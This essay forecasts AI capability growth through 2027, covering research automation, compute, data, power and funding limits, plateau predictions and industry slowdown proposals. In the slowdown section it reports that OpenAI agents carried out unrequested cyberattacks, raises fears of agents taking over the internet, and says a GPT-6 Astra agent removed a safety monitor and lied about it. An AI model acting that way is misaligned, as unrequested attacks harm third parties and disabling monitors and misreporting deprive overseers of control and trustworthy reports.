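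Other explanations attribute more of the progress to people and money. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two months, and quotes Anthropic as crediting the jump to human research, not AI help. Whatever caused it, such a jump raises the growth rate measured since October 2025.

Higher spending may also explain the acceleration. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. More revenue pays for more staff, data and chips for experiments. METR's confident statement covers only training compute, so it does not rule out these other purchases. But in the growth model, steady growth in spending produces steady progress, and progress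 accelerates only if spending grows faster than before. Anthropic's revenue had long been growing about tenfold a year, so spending can explain much of the company's progress more easily than it can explain the change of pace.

METR's guess of 80% is best read as the opinion of people who saw evidence that isn't public. The public evidence supports a substantial contribution from AI, but it fits a share of 50% about as well as 80%.

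### Compute as a bottleneck to automated research

Researchers learn whether a training method works by running it on chips, and faster coding does not shorten the run. Suppose one cycle of research takes five days of human work and five days of computation. If AI makes the human work ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 10 days to 5.5, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A further tenfold gain brings it to 5.05 days, only 9% faster. Even if the human work took no time, the computation would still take five days, so research could go at most twice as fast as it did originally.

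AI could loosen this limit by choosing better experiments, learning more from small ones or making the code run faster. In the growth model, the outcome depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that experimental compute could become a bottleneck if labour and compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. They add that AI might help with only some parts of research, in which case a shortage of human judgment about which ideas to pursue would hold back the rest. A shortage of inference compute could limit how many agents a company can run, and scarce data or training compute could keep better algorithms from producing better models.

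Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), applies METR's findings to the loop stage by stage:

1. **From capability to research labour.** A moderate rise in the ECI recently produced a large rise in the amount of research labour that AI supplies. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before.
2. **From labour to total research effort.** Progress roughly doubled in speed although compute growth had not accelerated. For Davidson this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour makes little difference unless compute keeps pace. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.
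3. **From effort to capability.** Some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, and not from more effort. This makes the last stage look a little stronger.

The stages work in sequence, so a weak stage limits the whole loop. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI caused it should put more weight on the last stage, since something must have sped up progress.

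But his argument against strong bottlenecks relies on METR's attribution. If reasoning models and human discoveries caused most of the acceleration, extra AI labour may have achieved little, and compute may already be the limit. Even if AI labour did cause it, a tenfold gain in productivity that only doubled the pace of progress would mean most of the extra labour was lost to duplicated effort or waiting for chips.

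Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might also never discover methods whose advantage depends on scale. Davidson counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against this worry, but it is weak evidence given METR's own doubts. METR also studied a company whose compute was still growing, so its findings are a poor test of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

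The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reject that inference. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up through AI alone, without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

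Their condition adds together two effects of better software on the search for further improvements:

(direct effect) + (effect of software on capability) × (effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the simple growth model, the direct effect equals 1 − β and the product of the other two equals λs, so the condition is again that λs is greater than β.

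They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the ECI, which they use to measure capability, must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. They concluded in September 2026, before METR's assessment, that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

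The 9% estimate is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it shares their weaknesses. The loop is further from the threshold if engineers overstate their gains, but it may be closer if METR is right about the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

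If the 9% figure is taken at face value, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Under the formula for steady growth, progress would eventually be about 2.5 times as fast as without AI help, provided that outside inputs kept growing. This is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, so METR's findings could hold without a self-sustaining loop.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could become very good at improving algorithms and scoring well on research benchmarks without becoming equally good at other valuable work. Rapid progress inside AI companies would then have a smaller effect on the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could also stop if AI became excellent at optimising code but not at the other kinds of discovery that better models require.

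Forecasts that AI research will be fully automated are based on a short record. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share of work that Claude leads rose quickly from almost nothing to 26%, but the remaining tasks may be harder than the ones it took over first. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop of AI improving AI does not sustain itself, but is uncertain whether progress would accelerate further after that.

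If compute were frozen instead and the loop had 60% of the required strength, software progress would slow. With β = 0.5, λs would be 0.3, and each doubling of software efficiency would take 15% longer than the one before (see the last column of the table of doubling times). At the historical rate of about threefold a year, efficiency doubles in under eight months, so the slowdown would lengthen only one or two doublings by the end of 2027.

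## What could slow or stop the growth

Faster research cannot raise capabilities for long if another essential input runs out. Developers need chips, electricity, money, training text and tasks they can grade, all in limited supply. Some critics think today's kind of model would reach a ceiling even with unlimited inputs. Companies can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

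### Why steady gains need multiplied inputs

Under the scaling law described earlier, loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute removes 11% of that loss, whatever the starting point. Halving that loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

Inputs would have to stop multiplying for this to mean that progress must soon slow, as critics often conclude. Suppose capability rises by 10 points each time compute quadruples. The table compares a developer that quadruples its compute every year with one that adds a fixed amount every year.

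| Year | Compute, multiplied by 4 each year | Gain in points | Compute, plus 3 units each year | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 256 | 10 | 13 | 1.9 |

Both developers face the same diminishing returns, but only the second slows down.

OpenAI's pre-training record may be a real example. Mowshowitz points out that its base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If gw is right that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training in those years, that largely explains the slowdown.

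No input can multiply forever. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the cost triples every year, it reaches $9 billion in 2028 and $81 billion in 2030. The largest companies could afford the 2028 run, but the 2030 run would take about as much money as Anthropic raised in its November 2026 stock market listing, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as the largest in history.

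### The stock of human text

The best-known forecast of an input running out is for text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they counted much more of the web as usable and predicted that, if trends continue, training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrain", that is, train a small model on extra text so that it is cheap to run.

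The revision put the usable stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024. If the largest training sets grew 2.5-fold a year from there, they would have reached the low estimate in the spring of 2026, and would reach 300 trillion in the summer of 2027 and the high estimate in late 2028. The supply of text could therefore easily limit training before the end of 2028, and it may already do so for some developers.

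Running out of new text would slow pre-training without stopping it. A fuller scaling law separates the model's size from its data:

loss = floor + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Once D stops growing, a larger model still reduces the second term, but the third does not change.

Villalobos and colleagues list three substitutes: synthetic data, learning from other fields with plentiful data, and methods that learn more from each token. Synthetic data work best where a program can filter out the errors, as it can for code but not for history essays.

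The results of 2026 give some support to the substitutes. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured began in February, in the first year of the forecast window. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as evidence from inside a closed lab that pre-training has not levelled off. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and synthetic data are easiest to check for code, so the curve may overstate how well developers can replace other kinds of text.

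### Chips, memory and electricity

The world's supply of AI computing capacity grew 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That is nearly fivefold a year. Growth was this fast partly because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips without much difficulty.

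A factory that raises the AI share of its chip output from 5% to 50% makes ten times as many AI chips, but converting the rest can at most double that number. Further growth has to come from new factories and better chips.

Memory is a particularly tight constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory of the same capacity. A new memory factory usually takes two to three years to produce much, so the factories already under construction in 2026 will largely determine the supply through 2028. In the meantime, chipmakers can use memory that would have gone into phones and computers, and developers can design models that need less of it.

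Electricity limits how large one site can be. A chip of the H100 generation, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At 40% of peak speed, finishing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290,000 of these chips and 400 megawatts. If a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest run in 2026 and multiplied that by four each year, its 2028 run would take 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Over the same 100 days, that would require about 3.2 gigawatts on such chips, or 1.6 gigawatts on chips that do twice as much work per watt. Meta said in 2025 that its planned site in Louisiana could grow to 5 gigawatts over several years.

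A single run of that size looks feasible, though delays are likely. Connecting a large site to the grid can take longer than building it. Companies avoid the wait by using on-site gas turbines and batteries, or by spreading a run over several sites. They can also use capacity that others leave idle. Second Thoughts reports that xAI cannot use its Colossus 1 data centre, so it is handing it to Anthropic.

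A shortage of computing capacity first affects the service customers get. By mid-2026, Anthropic was having frequent outages, and its attempts to free up capacity had accidentally made its coding product worse at least three times. A company this short of capacity has to choose between serving customers and running experiments.

Growth in chip supply is quite likely to slow before the end of 2028, but not to stop. If the compute used per run doubled each year instead of quadrupling, while efficiency tripled, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. Capability would rise at 72% of its earlier pace, or about 10 points a year on the ECI instead of 14.

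### Money

Investors are funding data centres in the expectation of revenue that AI companies do not yet have. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and its annualised revenue at just over $20 billion. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, nearly nine times revenue. Revenue would match that average after 17 months if it grew 4.7-fold a year, the pace Todd reports for the industry in 2025, or after a little over three years if it doubled annually. Even then, the company would have other costs.

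Unlike text, investment has no stock that runs down to a date. It could fall in any month if lenders or shareholders lost confidence. Consider a developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute, $40 billion to serve customers and $60 billion for research. Customers pay it $70 billion and investors supply the other $30 billion. If the investors leave, the developer will protect the service that earns its revenue, so research has to fall from $60 billion to $30 billion. (The example ignores salaries and other expenses.)

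How quickly research spending recovers depends on how fast revenue from customers grows. If revenue and the cost of serving customers both double in a year, $60 billion is again available for research by the end of that year. If both grow by half each year, recovery takes about two years. If revenue stays flat, research spending stays at half its former level. In the growth model of the previous section, with λ at 0.5, halving all research effort slows software progress by 29%.

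A crash would also leave the chips in place. Another company could buy a bankrupt owner's data centre at a lower price, as happened with disused telecoms cables after 2001. Growth in computing capacity would slow sharply because few companies would order the next generation of chips, but the existing machines would keep working for several years.

Two facts make a funding stop before the end of 2027 less likely. According to UA.News, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, which gives at least one leading developer a large reserve. Customers have also barely begun to use existing systems. An opinion piece in The National cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that found generative AI in use for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025, and argues that companies could find years of profitable uses even if frontier models stopped improving. Revenue could then keep growing.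 But businesses that adopt AI slowly may not pay soon enough to cover the debts.

### Tasks that a program can check

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it always solves, so as models improve, developers must keep finding harder tasks that can be graded reliably.

Long tasks are expensive to prepare. If a developer pays an engineer $120 an hour to confirm that a 40-hour task can be done, each task costs $4,800 and a set of 10,000 costs $48 million. If task length has to keep up with a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, each task two years later would take about 4,000 hours, roughly two years of one person's work, and the set would cost nearly $5 billion. Hand-made tasks would become impractical before the end of 2028.

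Developers have several ways around this. They can take an existing software project, remove a feature and the record of how it was written, and use the project's tests to grade the model's attempt to restore it. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof line by line however long the proof took to find, and there are plenty of unsolved problems. A second model can grade work against written criteria, although the first may learn to produce work that scores well without being good. Developers can also train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over to longer ones.

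This limit already affects work that can't be clearly graded, such as designing new evaluations. It is more likely to narrow progress than to end it. Software and mathematics could keep advancing quickly through 2028 while planning, judgment and choice of research direction improve slowly. If AI research itself depends on those slower skills, their slow improvement would eventually hold back the faster areas too.

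### Whether this kind of model has a ceiling

Three well-known researchers argue, for different reasons, that the design of today's models, rather than a shortage of inputs, will hold AI back.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a model which writes one token after another is bound to go wrong on long answers. If it makes an unrecoverable error with probability e at each token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

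(1 − e)ⁿ

Yann LeCun argues that if a language model has a probability e of making an error at each step, its chance of getting n steps right is (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially with length. But the formula sets no fixed ceiling, because halving e roughly doubles the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It also assumes that a model never repairs its mistakes, whereas reasoning models often go back and correct a step. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant error rate, its success rate should fall to 32% on eight-hour tasks and 3% on 24-hour tasks, but METR's fitted curve gives 43% and 28%. This is only moderate evidence against LeCun's argument, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also flatten the curve, and METR had few tasks of that length.

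LeCun also believes that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that AI needs an internal model of how the world works, learned largely from video and other sensory data. The software and mathematics results of 2026 do not test this. He could be right about robots while models keep improving at everything people do on a computer.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail on unfamiliar ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable test of this claim because its games are new to the player. On the same standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a much larger gain than one would expect if this weakness were permanent. However, the games have clear rules and goals, and developers can practise on the public ones. Marcus also argues that the recent gains owe much to conventional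 software around the network, such as code interpreters, and that this vindicates his long-standing call for hybrid systems. If so, the network alone may have a ceiling that does not apply to the systems companies sell.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in December 2024 that pre-training as developers knew it would end because there is only one internet. A year later he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research. OpenAI's loss curve counts against the view that pre-training could bring little further improvement. His claim that models generalise far worse than people is better supported. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of one kind of internal task and 25% of another, the sort of unevenness he described. Sutskever argued that further progress needs new ideas, but he did not predict that scores would stop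 rising. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also considers new ideas important and expects AI to help find them. Free Press Journal reports that he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027.

When Anthropic's chief executive said "we are near the end of the exponential" in an interview with Dwarkesh Podcast, he meant that AI was a few years from matching "a country of geniuses in a data center", not that its capabilities were nearing a ceiling.

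The 2026 results show that capabilities did not plateau at the level of the 2025 models. They cannot rule out a plateau at a higher level, because none of these arguments specifies a level or date at which progress should stop.

### Slowing down on purpose

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to improve capabilities more slowly (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

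Amodei gave two reasons to slow AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

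On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeal, which did not ask for a halt in training, with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because METR finished collecting evidence in October, too soon for a plan published in September to show much effect.

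Anthropic took its first large step toward slowing down on 30 November, when it announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which CEO Dario Amodei announced the delay, again rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but says the industry has to slow down enough to proceed safely. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident caused the delay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough in January.

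Six weeks is a short delay relative to the pace of progress. If all frontier development slipped by six weeks, the best ECI score at the end of 2027 would be about 1.6 points lower and the longest time horizon about a quarter shorter. The real effect should be smaller, because other developers are still training and Anthropic can use the time to improve its methods.

Outsiders also cannot confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. The author still believes that some training run was moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

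Anthropic is also testing a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. A waiting period weakens the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because companies have to work with older models. In 90 days the ECI rises by about 3.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point makes AI research 9% more productive. On those figures, a 90-day wait would leave AI research about a quarter less productive at any given time than it would otherwise be, so progress would continue but more slowly.

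According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He thinks voluntary restraint isn't enough because a single company that ignores it could endanger the public.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise them as safeguards improve. Altman expects near-term progress to be limited by the ability to monitor and align models (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI has reason to worry about monitoring, since it disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

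OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement among companies, while Amodei wants the law to set them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. As of early December, neither plan bound anyone except its proposer. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and a company that pauses alone has a strong reason to end the pause.

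A deliberate slowdown could flatten public benchmark scores in 2027, especially if several companies joined in or governments required it, but that would not be evidence of a technical limit. Companies would keep receiving chips and researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, so the first large training run afterward might bring an unusually big jump in capabilities. A company can end a voluntary pause within weeks, much faster than a legislature can rewrite a rule that relied on it.

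## Past plateau predictions and the chance of one by the end of 2027

Since deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) began to dominate AI in 2012, people have predicted many times that limits like these would bring progress to a general stop. None of those predictions had come true by December 2026, though several narrower ones had. Predictions of a boom have often failed too.

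### Plateau predictions from 2017 to 2025

Some of the best-known plateau predictions came from people inside the field. They included François Chollet, who worked at Google and had written the popular neural network library Keras; Jerome Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook; and Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT and published his prediction with three co-authors in *IEEE Spectrum*. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within a few days of each other that the newest models had disappointed their developers. In August 2025, GPT-5 disappointed many reviewers, and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI never got much better.

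| Date | Claim | Stated reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Chollet: deep learning has reached diminishing returns on most problems it transformed, such as vision and speech | Gains had become small in 2016 and 2017 | Image recognition did slow, but language models began to improve quickly |
| January 2018 | Marcus: deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | It needs huge amounts of data and copes badly with unfamiliar cases | GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) did many tasks without separate training for each |
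| December 2019 | Pesenti: AI will hit a wall, and "in many ways we already have" | Leading experiments cost ten times more each year, and nobody could afford nine or ten figures | GPT-4 cost over $100 million, according to Sam Altman |
| September 2021 | Thompson and co-authors: progress will become much slower unless methods change | Halving an image classifier's error takes over 500 times the computation | Methods changed, and companies also spent far more |
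| March 2022 | Marcus: "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | Scaling improves word prediction, not comprehension | GPT-4 came out a year later, but models still made things up |
| November 2024 | News reports: larger models bring smaller gains | Developers are short of new high-quality text | OpenAI's pre-training loss barely fell until February 2026, but reasoning training kept improving its models |
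| August 2025 | Critics of GPT-5: language models may not get much better | GPT-5 seemed a small step after a long wait | The best ECI score rose from 150 to 166 in 13 months |

Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Two other models released in 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 164 and 162, so the rise since GPT-5 does not depend on one unusual result.

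### Which claims held up

Most of these people did not predict that progress would stop across the board. Chollet was describing problems on which deep learning had already succeeded. Thompson and his co-authors wrote that progress would slow unless developers found new methods, which they did. It is fairer to score each claim separately than to score the people.

| Claim | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
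| Each further gain takes far more compute than the last | Correct |
| Developers will be unable to pay for it | Wrong |
| Larger pre-training runs bring little improvement | Looked correct at OpenAI until February 2026, wrong since |
| Systems stay unreliable even as their scores rise | Correct |
| Progress in general is about to stop | Wrong |

Pesenti's claim about cost was the easiest to check because he named a price, and OpenAI paid it within four years. He described the trend in costs correctly but underestimated how much investors would spend once the models became products.

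The claim about reliability has held up best. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own agents, which succeeded on only 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run. These results do not show that progress has stopped, because reliability can improve from year to year and still be too low for an employer.

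In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus reviews the claims in his 2022 article one by one and marks nearly all of them as still true or still open. He would change little except the examples and the title, which he would soften slightly to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. He also notes that Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun and Sam Altman had by then acknowledged that a plateau might be coming.

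Marcus's grades are mostly fair if his claims are read as he wrote them. Many concern trustworthy AI or genuine understanding, and higher benchmark scores could not refute those. He was too generous to himself on driverless cars, where he found "still no commercial rollout". By March 2024 Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix for more than three years and in San Francisco for several months. Most of the argument was about the article's title, which many readers took as a forecast that progress would stop. That forecast failed, although Marcus can reasonably reply that the article was about obstacles to general intelligence.

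None of the claims of a general stop came with a date. This makes a hit rate hard to calculate, because a critic who says that deep learning is hitting a wall can always be called early rather than wrong. The November 2024 reports were more useful because they described something measurable, the gain from larger pre-training runs. They told readers something true about pre-training at OpenAI over the next 15 months, but anyone who applied them to AI in general missed the arrival of reasoning models.

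### The AI winters

AI has stalled before, at least in its funding and reputation. Some histories date the first "AI winter" to about 1973. The US defence research agency DARPA reduced its spending on AI around then, and the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that historians disagree about when early AI progress slowed. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook describes "a dose of reality" from 1966, when an advisory committee saw no immediate prospect of translating scientific text by machine and the US government stopped funding the work. Nils Nilsson, another historian of the field, instead calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered explosive growth at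 MIT's AI laboratory in 1974. He recalled that a few years later, methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed outside their narrow fields. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, ended in 1992 well short of its goal.

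By the strict definition, the winters are doubtful examples of a plateau, because capability did not clearly stop growing in either period. Nobody kept an index like the ECI then, but chess offers a partial record. MIT's Mac Hack played like an ordinary club player in 1967, Belle reached master level in 1983, and Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988. Chess programs benefited from faster computers whether or not AI was popular. Other areas, such as machine translation and neural networks, did stagnate for years.

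### The record of over-optimism

Optimists' failed predictions are older and more numerous. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1959 I. J. Good estimated that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 15 years later than his 1959 central estimate of 1979.

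The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Muehlhauser reports that 27% of them expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% within 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group was clearly wrong, and few people would say the second group's prediction had fully come true by its 2022 deadline.

Muehlhauser also found that popular accounts exaggerate the early hype. Marvin Minsky denied making a prediction that Life magazine attributed to him in 1970, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, and the article contained obvious errors, including the name "Ronald Turing". Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing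 with customers face to face. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the boom of the 1980s was about commercial expert systems. The familiar story that experts promise human-level AI every decade and fail each time is therefore based mainly on one generation of experts.

Later optimists made a more specific mistake by treating a forecast about one skill as a forecast about a whole occupation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Eight years later, Marcus wrote that it had not replaced a single radiologist. Programs did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility.

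### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a better test because it contains many dated numbers. It describes AI research becoming fully automated during 2027 and superintelligence following within months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. By July 2026, more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

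The grade in the February assessment depends on how the predictions are combined. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace was 75% and the median 84%. To their credit, the authors preferred a less flattering method, grouping predictions by category, which gave 58% to 66%. They were still assessing their own predictions, however.

Naam is much harsher. He compares the length of task that the scenario expected AI to manage by now with what OpenAI's and Google's agents do inside those companies, and finds the scenario's figure more than 100 times too high at 80% success, or close to seven doublings. As he acknowledges, the scenario's forecast was for METR's kind of task and included a warning that real work might be different. His criticism applies to readers who took the forecast to cover ordinary research work.

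Progress at 65% to 75% of a scenario's predicted pace means the scenario was too optimistic, but it is not a plateau. At 65%, the year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, without adjusting for slower growth in compute and staff. A prediction that capabilities would level off in 2025 would have been much less accurate.

### Recent forecasts that were too low

In the past few years, forecasters have more often underestimated measurable AI capabilities than overestimated them. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave AI an average chance of about 9% of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it about 2%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

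The same thing happened with time horizons. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, and the 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. One month later METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by the autumn GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, roughly the forecast's 80th percentile. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is not exact.

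The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake about its own test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, had failed every time.

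These examples somewhat overstate the pattern, because forecasters have more reason to write about a result that surprised them than one they estimated about right. They also concern tests with clear success criteria. Forecasts of AI's effect on an occupation, or on the length of real research tasks, have tended to be too high. Both kinds of error are consistent with the gap between test scores and useful work in OpenAI's internal data.

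### Two base rates for a stall

The historical record can also supply a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Laplace's rule turns a short record into a probability. If an event happened in s of n past trials, the chance of it on the next trial is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every underlying chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A practical advantage is that it never gives a chance of zero to something that has not happened yet.

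Deep learning's modern era began in 2012, and 14 years have passed without a general stall. With s = 0 and n = 14, the chance of one starting in the next year is 1/16, or 6.3%. A longer record starts with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave AI its name. Two AI winters began in the following 70 years, so s = 2, n = 70 and the chance is 3/72, or 4.2%. These two estimates are close, but other reasonable choices give quite different ones.

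| Reference class | Stalls begun | Years | Chance of one starting next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI since 1956, if the winters stopped funding but not capability | 0 | 70 | 1.4% |
| AI since 1956 | 2 | 70 | 4.2% |
| AI since 1956, without the years already spent in a winter (about 13) | 2 | 57 | 5.1% |
| Deep learning since 2012 | 0 | 14 | 6.3% |
| Large language models since GPT-3 in 2020 | 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
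| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 0 | 2 | 25% |

The last two rows give high figures only because their records are short. Starting the count at the latest breakthrough discards most of the evidence, which makes the future look very uncertain. Starting in 2012 has the opposite bias, because people chose that year in hindsight as the beginning of a success.

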